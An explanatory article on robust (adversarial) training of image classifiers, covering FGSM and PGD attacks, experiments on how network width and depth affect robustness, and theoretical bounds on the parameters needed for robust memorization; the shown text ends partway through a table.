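# Model capacity and sample complexity requirements of robust training

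## Standard and robust training, capacity and sample complexity

Robust training fits a classifier so that its answers stay correct under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. A classifier is a program, in this literature nearly always a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Standard training fits the network to unaltered labelled examples. Robust training, which many papers call adversarial training or min-max training, fits it to the most damaging permitted version of each example. This requires more resources than standard training, and most research on the extra requirements concerns the size of the network and the number of training examples.

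### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimizer to find the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. People could hardly see the changes, yet in one set of pictures AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. A second network often misclassified the same altered image, even if it had a different number of layers or was trained on a separate half of the data, so the effect is not specific to a single training run.

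General fragility to noise does not explain adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

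Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect of adversarial perturbations, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear classifier multiplies each of the d input coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight. With d = 3,072 (a small colour image), ε = 0.03 and weights of size 0.1, the change is about 9. If the directions are chosen at random instead, most of the shifts cancel and the typical change is ε·m·√d, or about 0.17, which is 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for much the same calculation to apply to them.

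### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for the network's p parameters, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for input x gets further from the right label y. Standard training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

and robust training for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big].$$

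The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the whole population of possible examples. Nobody has the whole population, so training uses the average over the n examples at hand.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective central to the field, though its origins in statistics go back to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximization holds the network fixed and searches the permitted perturbations δ for the one that increases the loss the most, as an attacker would. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss at the perturbed inputs. Each step of robust training draws a batch of images, attacks each of them using the current network, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, and updates θ. The attack has to start afresh at each step because the previous update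 changed the network.

The worst δ changes whenever θ does, so it isn't obvious that this procedure reduces the right quantity. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, shows that for smooth functions the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their units have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the gradients anyway and saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

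### The ℓ∞ ball and three datasets

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets every coordinate of the input change at once, each by at most ε. The inputs this allows form a box centred on x, called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Most experiments on the requirements of robust training use this ball and the following datasets.

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*: handwritten digits in 784 grey pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
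- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Three colour channels per pixel make d = 3,072.
- SVHN, from Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*: over 600,000 digits cropped from Street View photographs of house numbers. Most of them sit in a supplementary split. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training digits, 531,131 extra ones and 26,032 for testing.

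The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each image has 3,072 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and each value takes one of 256 brightness levels. The adversary (whoever or whatever picks δ) may change each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this radius as ε = 8.

On MNIST the usual radius is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times as large. The task is still reasonable because almost all MNIST pixels are either blank or fully inked. A blank pixel pushed up to 0.3 remains well below an inked pixel pushed down to 0.7, so rounding each pixel at 0.5 would undo the attack on a purely black-and-white image. Past a radius of 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues note, the adversary can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier of any size can recover the digit.

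### FGSM and PGD

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at any practical scale, so researchers approximate it. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as linear around x and jumps straight to the corner of the box where a linear loss would be highest:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

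For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exact. If the labels y are +1 and −1 and the score is w·x + b, the worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, the radius times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a single long jump can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

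$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The projection Π moves any coordinate outside the box back to the nearest face. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box and used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

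PGD is worth the extra computation. Mądry and colleagues point out that networks trained with the early one-step attacks withstood those attacks but were completely vulnerable to slightly more elaborate iterative ones. As evidence that PGD does better, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places in the box of allowed perturbations with nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. This makes it plausible that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, but it proves nothing about attacks that don't use gradients.

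PGD can miss adversarial examples, as their own MNIST network shows. When perturbations were limited by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) rather than by the largest change to any one pixel, PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even at radii large enough to change which digit a person reads. An attack that didn't use gradients fooled the network much more easily, probably because the first layer had learned to round pixel values, which leaves no gradient to follow. A robust error measured with PGD is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error.

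### Capacity, sample complexity and the two errors

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the two error rates for a classifier f as follows:

$$\text{standard error} = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr\big[\,f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

An example counts as a robust error if the model misclassifies any point in the box. Since the adversary may leave x unchanged, robust error is never lower than standard error. For both, accuracy is one minus the error.

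Capacity means how rich a set of functions a network can represent. The usual measures are the number of parameters p and the width, which is the number of units or filters in a layer. The number of parameters between two layers is roughly the product of their widths, so doubling the width throughout a network about quadruples p, and a network ten times wider has about a hundred times the parameters.

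In principle, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function, including robust ones, if the layer has enough units. Goodfellow and colleagues cited this theorem in defence of deep networks, since a linear classifier can't stay constant near each training point and still give different points different labels. But the theorem doesn't specify how many units are needed or guarantee that training will find the function. Goodfellow and colleagues increased their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer when they trained on FGSM examples. With standard training, the wider network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14% on MNIST, while mixing adversarial examples into training reduced the error to 0.78% on average. They also warned that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that is too weak to fit its data.

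Sample complexity is the number n of training examples needed to reach a given test error. It depends on what one assumes about the data. One can calculate n for a particular distribution, such as two overlapping clouds of points, or look for a worst-case number that suffices for every distribution. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that theorists can supply worst-case numbers for many models, but that practitioners get little use out of them. A claim that robustness "needs more data" can be true for one distribution but false for the worst case, so it matters which of the two a theorem addresses.

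### Splitting robust test error into fit and generalization

Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur give the textbook account of what makes a learning algorithm do well: it must make the training error small, and it must make the gap between training and test error small. The same account carries over to robust training once every error becomes a robust error:

**robust test error = robust training error + robust generalization gap**

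This holds by definition, because the gap is the difference between the other two quantities. The two terms help diagnose whether a network lacks capacity or data. The first is large when the network has too little capacity to classify the boxes around its own training examples. If it classifies those boxes correctly but fails on the boxes around new examples, the second term is large and the network needs more data.

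In a hypothetical case, two networks are robustly trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at radius 8/255, and an attack then makes each misclassify 5,000 of the 10,000 test images.

| | Training images fooled | Robust training error | Robust generalization gap | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 23,000 | 46% | 4 points | 50% |
| Wide network | 1,000 | 2% | 48 points | 50% |

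The two networks need opposite treatment, although they are equal in the last column. More data would normally raise the narrow network's training error, because there is more to fit, and lower its test error. The two errors would meet somewhere between 46% and 50%, so even unlimited images would lower test error by at most four points. The wide network could gain at most two points from a better fit, so it needs something that closes the gap between its training and test error. More training images are the obvious candidate.

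In practice, the effects of capacity and sample size are harder to separate. Widening the network can raise or lower the gap between robust training and test error, as well as change how well the network fits the training data. More data gives the network more perturbation boxes to fit, so a network large enough for 50,000 images may be too small for 500,000. High robust training error can also have causes other than a small network, such as an optimizer that got stuck or a radius so large that boxes of different classes overlap. Attacks give only a lower bound on robust error, so a weak attack makes both training and test error look too low and can distort the gap between them.

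Two claims started the research on how much capacity and data robust training requires. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues claimed that a network needs "significantly larger capacity" to withstand strong attacks than to classify unperturbed examples; they softened this to "a larger capacity" in the final version of the paper. They reasoned that a boundary that must stay clear of a whole box around every example may have to bend far more than one that only separates the examples. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues claimed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an ordinary one, and suggested that this partly explains why robust classifiers are hard to train. The first claim is about fitting the training data and the second is about generalizing from it, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

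## The width experiments of 2017 and later tests of width

Mądry and colleagues supported the capacity claim with a drawing and a set of experiments. In the drawing, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through several of the squares that represent the points' ℓ∞ balls. A network could therefore be large enough to separate the points but too small to separate the squares.

The drawing doesn't show whether this happens with real digits or photographs, so Mądry and colleagues trained the same network designs at different widths on original images, FGSM examples or PGD examples.

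### MNIST networks from two filters upwards

The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image, followed by one ordinary hidden layer. The first convolutional layer had 2 filters, the second had 4, and the hidden layer had 64 units. Mądry and colleagues doubled all three numbers four times, ending with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. The largest network had roughly 250 times as many parameters as the smallest. The perturbation radius was 0.3.

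Small networks could learn to classify the digits accurately under standard training, but under PGD training they ended up giving the same answer for every image. PGD training began to work as the networks grew, and the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from these results that PGD training is useless for low-capacity models and gets more effective as capacity rises. A network of the largest size classified 98.8% of the original test digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

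A small network might collapse to a single class because robust training counts only the loss on attacked images, and that loss can be lower for a network that ignores its input than for one that is accurate on the original images. The loss in these experiments is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the right label. If a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% whatever the image, its loss is always ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If one digit has a slightly higher probability than the rest, that digit becomes the network's answer every time. Suppose another network classifies the original digits almost perfectly, but an attack can always push the probability of the right digit down to 5%. Its loss on attacked images is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A network that is both accurate and robust would have a lower loss than either,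 but it needs a boundary that goes around the boxes, and a network with 2 and 4 filters may have no parameter setting that produces one.

The collapse does not prove that the small networks lack a robust setting, since training may have failed to find one. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that weak models "may fail to converge", which sounds as if the optimizer failed. In the final version, the small networks converge, but to predicting a fixed class. The first version also used a different experiment, with a radius of 0.1 and widths starting from 8 hidden units instead of 64. Only a proof about parameter counts, the subject of the next section, can rule out a robust setting.

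### CIFAR-10 at two widths

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a ResNet, a network built from blocks that add their input back to their output. They compared the ordinary version with one ten times wider. The radius was 8/255, and the PGD attack took 7 steps in training and 20 on the test images.

| Training examples | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Training loss |
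|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Original images | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The last column gives each network's loss on the kind of example it was trained on. With original images, the loss is nearly the same at both widths, so the simple network already had enough capacity to fit them. With PGD examples, the simple network's loss stalled at 1.11, while the wide network's fell to 0.0218. This means the geometric mean probability of the right label rose from 33% to 98%. This is the paper's best evidence for the capacity claim, because the same simple network could fit the original photographs but not the PGD examples made from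 them.

Widening the network solved the fitting problem but raised accuracy on attacked test images only from 43.7% to 45.8%. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network gives the right label a probability of at most one half. The wide network's average loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images therefore means that it misclassified at most about 3% of them. It misclassified 50% of the test images under the same 7-step attack. The robust generalization gap is thus at least about 47 percentage points, and the 2018 work on sample complexity was an attempt to explain gaps of this kind.

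Among the PGD-trained networks, greater width raised accuracy by 7.9 points on unattacked test images but by only 2.1 points under PGD. The simple network still classified about 55% of the test images it had originally classified correctly when they were attacked (43.7 out of 79.4), compared with 52% for the wide network.

The two FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on the original images, and both had zero accuracy under PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbations are so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from them. FGSM accuracy exceeded standard accuracy by 3.5 points in the simple network and by 4.8 points in the wide one, so the extra capacity did not prevent label leaking, although Mądry and colleagues had taken it as a sign of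 insufficient capacity in their first version. The final version drops that remark and attributes the effect to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

The CIFAR-10 evidence comes from only two network sizes, with a single figure for each. That is too few to show at what width the fit becomes possible, or whether test accuracy would keep rising beyond the wide network. The MNIST experiment has five sizes, but on a much easier dataset. The evidence is more consistent with the softened capacity claim of the final version than with the original claim, at least for robustness on new images. Mądry and colleagues expected even larger networks to do better on CIFAR-10.

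### Does width help without robust training?

Mądry and colleagues also reported that "capacity alone helps", but claimed only that wider networks resist one-step attacks somewhat better even after standard training. In the table, widening the standard-trained network raises accuracy from 27.5% to 32.7% under FGSM, but only from 0.8% to 3.5% under PGD, which is still too low to be useful.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, repeated the test with a stronger attack. They trained networks with four convolutional and three fully connected layers in the standard way on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, multiplying the number of filters by various factors. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it still got right. Wider networks did better against FGSM and PGD, but not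 against the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which runs an optimizer to find a small perturbation that changes the answer. Sun and colleagues concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness to standard-trained networks.

They also found a likely reason for the discrepancy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrank as the networks got wider. FGSM and PGD follow that gradient, whereas CW uses a different objective. If this explains the discrepancy, the wider networks had become harder to attack with FGSM and PGD but were no safer overall. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks differed in more than strength, with CW measuring perturbations in straight-line distance. The objection also applies only to standard training. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the CW objective against their wide PGD-trained network, its accuracy was 46.8%, close to the 45.8% under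 ordinary PGD.

Results are similar for semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked a range of existing segmentation networks. The smallest, E-Net, has 1.5 megabytes of parameters, while Dilated-Net has 512.6, over 300 times as much. Attacks damaged the two to a similar degree, except that Dilated-Net was more robust to one-step attacks with a radius of at least 4 brightness levels. Removing one of Dilated-Net's modules made it slightly more robust, even though the module improves accuracy on original images. These networks differ in design as well as size, and Arnab and colleagues caution that one cannot really compare capacity across designs. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of widening a given network, but it is evidence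 against using parameter count to guess which of two standard-trained networks is more robust.

### Depth on ImageNet

The idea that robustness requires larger networks predates the 2017 experiments. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They used the Inception v3 network and a deeper version with two extra blocks of layers. They replaced half of each 32-image batch with adversarial examples from a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network considers least likely.

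At a radius of 8 brightness levels, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.5% in the smaller network and from 30.0% to 75.6% in the deeper one. The smaller network therefore gained more, 47.3 percentage points against 45.6, although Kurakin and colleagues write that the deeper model benefits more from adversarial training. The deeper network's lead under attack was 2.8 points without adversarial training and 1.1 points with it. On original images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in the deeper network and 0.8 in the smaller one. These differences between the networks are all small, and they don't show that robust training has any special need for depth.

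These networks were also not robust to iterative attacks, which mattered in later work. An iterative attack with a radius of 16 levels reduced the accuracy of the Inception v3 trained on one-step examples to 1.5%. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples instead, robustness did not improve and accuracy on original images fell considerably. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

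Experiments by Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, suggest that size may not have been the main obstacle. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a 30-step PGD attack at a radius of 16 levels, and tested it with a 2,000-step attack. The same network's accuracy under attack was 20.9% when every training batch contained both original and attacked images, and 39.2% when they left out the original images.

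Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch. Original and attacked images have different averages, so the averages of a mixed batch fit neither kind. When the two kinds of image were normalized separately, accuracy under attack was 38.3% even with the originals included. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended using batch normalization with mixed batches. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so this can't be the whole explanation of the 2016 failure, but it is at least as plausible as a lack of parameters.

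Xie and Yuille then made the network deeper, up to a ResNet-638. In robust training, accuracy under attack kept rising substantially up to that depth, whereas in standard training, adding layers to a network as deep as ResNet-152 improves accuracy only marginally. They argue that attacked images form a more complex distribution than original ones and that a network needs more layers to fit it.

Xie and Yuille's result looks more favourable to capacity than the CIFAR-10 table does, possibly because of the difference between fitting and generalizing. Kurakin and colleagues remark that even the best ImageNet models of their day had high training error. If a network has not yet fitted its training set, extra layers can still reduce the first term of robust test error. The wide CIFAR-10 network had already fitted nearly all its attacked training images, so extra capacity could do little to reduce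 that term. The accuracy levels in the two studies aren't comparable, because Xie and Yuille's attack targets a single randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier for a network to withstand than an attack that can target any wrong class.

### Wider networks and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, used CIFAR-10 to study why width had helped so little. For an example to be robust, the network must classify the original image correctly and give the same answer everywhere in the box around it. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. Stability alone is not enough, because a network that always gives the same answer, like the collapsed MNIST networks, is perfectly stable.

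The training objective splits in the same way:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\lambda\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the bracket, weighted by λ, measures how much an attack can add to it. When λ = 1, the ordinary loss cancels, leaving the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. A popular variant called TRADES replaces the bracket with a measure of how far an attack can shift the network's predicted probabilities, usually with λ = 6.

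Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. A WideResNet is a ResNet whose number of filters is multiplied by the width factor. They tested each network with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255 and repeated every experiment three times.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max training, λ = 1: standard accuracy | 77.3% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Min-max training, λ = 1: stability | 66.5% | 62.2% | 61.6% |
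| Min-max training, λ = 1: robust accuracy | 48.0% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| Min-max training, best λ tried: robust accuracy | 49.2% (λ = 1.25) | 54.4% (λ = 1.75) | 55.8% (λ = 2) |
| TRADES, λ = 6: robust accuracy | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES, best λ tried: robust accuracy | 48.0% (λ = 9) | 55.6% (λ = 12) | 56.4% (λ = 18) |

At λ = 1, going from width 1 to width 10 raises robust accuracy by 2.1 points, the same gain Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. Standard accuracy rises by over 8 points, but stability falls by about 5, so much of the gain on original images is lost under attack. With the best λ for each width, robust accuracy rises by 6.5 points for min-max training and 8.4 points for TRADES. Earlier researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and used the same value for a large one, which made width look less useful than it is.

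The gain of only 2.1 points in the 2017 table was partly due to leaving λ at 1, and a wide network with a suitable λ generalizes noticeably better. Even so, the best network in these experiments fails on over 43% of attacked test images. Most of the improvement comes from the first increases in width. Going from width 5 to width 10 roughly quadruples the number of parameters but, with the best λ, adds only 1.4 points for min-max training and 0.8 for TRADES.

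The pattern holds up fairly well elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, raising λ from 6 to 18 took the widest network from 30.5% to 33.0%. With DenseNet, a different architecture, the wider network also did better with a larger λ, but only by about a third of a point. Tuning λ for a wide network takes a lot of computing time, so Wu and colleagues proposed an automatic method. It records the ratio between the two terms of the objective in a well-tuned thin network, then adjusts λ while training the wide one to keep that ratio. At width 10, this matched the best hand-tuned result in 50 GPU hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the resulting network scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

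It is less clear why wider networks should be less stable. Wu and colleagues explain it through the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change within the box. An attack of radius ε can raise the loss by at most ε times this constant. They prove that for fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, the constant is at most on the order of the square root of width times depth. This upper bound grows with width, but the constant itself may not, and in practice the weights may move far from their starting values. Wu and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive, because wider networks generally had larger local Lipschitz constants during TRADES training on CIFAR-10.

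Despite the apparent conflict, this finding is compatible with that of Sun and colleagues, who saw gradients shrink as networks got wider. They used standard training and took the median gradient, while Wu and colleagues used robust training and took the largest gradient they found during an attack.

### Where in the network the capacity sits

Wu and colleagues widened the whole network by the same factor, while Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied its parts separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. A WideResNet has three stages, each made of a series of blocks, with five blocks per stage in the standard 34-layer version. Huang and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD.

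The standard design, with 46 million parameters, ranked 45th. The best network had 9 blocks in the first stage, 7 in the second and 1 in the last. It had 22 million parameters and an accuracy under PGD of 54.0%, compared with 51.4% for the standard design. Some networks with over 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million, and results among those with about 20 million differed by up to 6 points. The five best networks all had 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage.

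Width showed the same pattern. The last stage has the most filters, so reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 removed 63% of the network's parameters. This raised accuracy under PGD from 52.0% to 54.3% and left standard accuracy at 87%. Narrowing either of the first two stages made the network less robust. But removing the last stage altogether lowered robustness to about 2 points below that of the standard design.

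Differences of well under a point between these networks may be noise, because the same design scored differently in the paper's two experiments. The standard design reached 51.4% in the depth experiment and 52.0% in the width experiment, and the network with the narrowed last stage reached 54.3% and 55.0%. The best of the 125 networks will also look slightly better than it is, since the ranking depends partly on luck with the test images. The advantage of a small last stage is larger than these effects and appears in both experiments, so it is probably real for this architecture under PGD.

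The rule's benefit is less certain under stronger attacks. Huang and colleagues applied the rule to other architectures and robust training methods and report consistent gains of 1 to 3 points. But under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, when each network is evaluated at its best point in training, the gains range from 0.2 to 1.6 points, and several are no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

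Huang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, attribute their results to the Lipschitz constant, and they prove an upper bound on it that grows with width and depth. Their proof assumes random weights, so it does not directly describe a trained network. In their own experiments, narrowing the second stage reduced the whole network's measured constant but improved neither stability nor robustness, which is awkward for their explanation. A lower constant evidently isn't enough if the network loses capacity it needs to fit the data.

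Finally, they took the design with the narrow last stage and scaled the width of all three stages together.

| Parameters (millions) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.27 | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.05 | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.33 | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68.12 | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Increasing the network from 4 million to 68 million parameters raises accuracy under PGD by only 1.3 points, and the last increase in size adds almost nothing. Huang and colleagues reached 66.5% with the same 68-million-parameter network when they used a different training method and 500,000 additional images.

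## Why a robust fit takes more parameters

The 2017 drawing, in which a line separates the points but not the squares around them, doesn't show how many more parameters are needed to separate the squares. Since 2019, theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of parameters a robust fit needs, and upper bounds that are always enough. These proofs cover every parameter setting, which a training experiment cannot do.

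### Robust memorization and the ratio ρ

A network memorizes a training set if it gives all n training points their assigned labels, however arbitrary those labels are. Robust memorization is stricter: the network must give the right label at every point in a ball of radius ε around each training point. The difficulty depends on how close balls with different labels come to each other. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express this as the robustness ratio

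$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{\tfrac12\times\text{smallest distance between differently labelled training points}}.$$

At ρ = 0 the task is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels touch, so no continuous function can label both correctly. Above 1 they overlap. The size of ε alone doesn't matter, because if all inputs and ε are multiplied by ten, dividing the first layer's weights by ten gives the same outputs.

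Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that about √n parameters are enough for ordinary memorization of any n points, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network can have fewer parameters than points because one weight can have enough digits to store the labels of many points. This result and the memorization bounds below concern ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

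A ReLU network needs at least on the order of √n parameters to be able to memorize any n labelled points. The VC dimension v of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A class that can memorize any n labelled points therefore has v ≥ n. For ReLU networks with p parameters, v is at most of order p², so n is also at most of order p².

### What larger balls cost

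When ρ is close to 1, the minimum number of parameters rises to about √(nd). Gao and colleagues (2019) and Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved this by showing that robust memorizers need a VC dimension of order nd instead of n.

A single pair of training points shows where the extra factor of d comes from. Suppose d positions are marked, one at distance 1 along each coordinate axis. One training point, labelled A, is at a vector s whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and the other, labelled B, is at −s. If the balls have radius √(d−1), the ball around s reaches the marked position on every axis where s has a +1, and the ball around −s reaches the rest. The choice of s therefore fixes the labels of all d positions, and any of the 2^d combinations is possible. Robustly memorizing two points thus allows d points to be labelled freely,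 and n/2 such pairs, placed far apart, allow nd/2.

The two training points are 2√d apart, so this construction requires ρ to be at least √(1−1/d). For d = 3,072 that is 0.9998, so the balls almost touch. Kim and colleagues proved that for smaller ρ the same kind of argument gives a bound of only √(n/(1−ρ²)), which is 2.3 times √n at ρ = 0.9.

For moderate ρ, Kim and colleagues get a much larger count from the width of the first layer. They take a dataset with one label at the origin and the other label at distance 1 along each of the d axes. A first layer with m units multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows, and this matrix ignores every displacement in a space of at least d−m dimensions. If such a displacement leads from the origin's ball into another ball, later layers receive identical values for two inputs that need different labels. The squared distances from the d axis points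 to a space of d−m dimensions always add up to m, so at least one axis point lies within √(m/d) of it. The displacements between the origin's ball and an axis point's ball fill a ball of radius ρ around that axis point. To keep the ignored space out of all these balls, ρ can be at most √(m/d), which means a width m of at least ρ²d. With n points in general, some datasets need a first layer of width at least

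$$\rho^2\,\min(n-1,\,d).$$

Small balls take fewer parameters to fit because one can project the data into a few dimensions without making the balls overlap. A suitable projection from d dimensions to m multiplies the distances between points by roughly √(m/d), while the balls keep their radius ρ. The balls stay apart as long as ρ is below about 0.4·√(m/d). For larger ρ, m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d, so the width of this construction matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, whenever n exceeds d.

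*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) uses a similar projection to show that for small radii the width need only grow with the logarithm of n. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a width of 28 is enough for any ρ up to about 0.001, though the depth grows in proportion to n. The paper also proves that at a fixed width k below d, the largest ρ that a network can guarantee shrinks like n^(−2/k), so the constant-width networks of Vardi and colleagues lose robustness as the dataset grows. However, the constant in that proof is so large that for 50,000 points it only rules out widths of 1 and 2.

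The table gives Kim and colleagues' bounds for the CIFAR-10 training set, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| ρ | Parameters that some dataset needs | Parameters that are enough for every dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000007 or less | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000 |
| 0.3 | 850,000 | 3.8 billion |
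| 0.9 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

In the first row, √n contributes only 224 parameters. The other 3,072 are the weights that connect a single unit to the input. The √(nd) bound for nearly touching balls is about 12,400, less than the first-layer bound at ρ = 0.3. The construction behind the figure of 15,000 may mislabel an arbitrarily small part of each ball.

The upper figures also depend on which weights are counted. Kim and colleagues count every weight, including zeros, as practitioners usually do. Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights and show that about nd of them, or 154 million before logarithmic factors, are enough when ρ is below one half. With either method, the gap between the two columns is very large at moderate ρ, and nobody knows where in that gap the number of parameters required lies.

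Robust memorization is proven to need no extra parameters only up to ρ = 1/(5n√d), which is below one ten-millionth here. From there up to a ρ of about 0.02, the lower bound on parameters is no higher than for ordinary memorization, so whether robustness requires more parameters in that range is an open question.

### Where real images fall on the scale

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any one coordinate) between training images with different labels. The ratio ρ is the radius divided by half the smallest such distance.

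| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Radius ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
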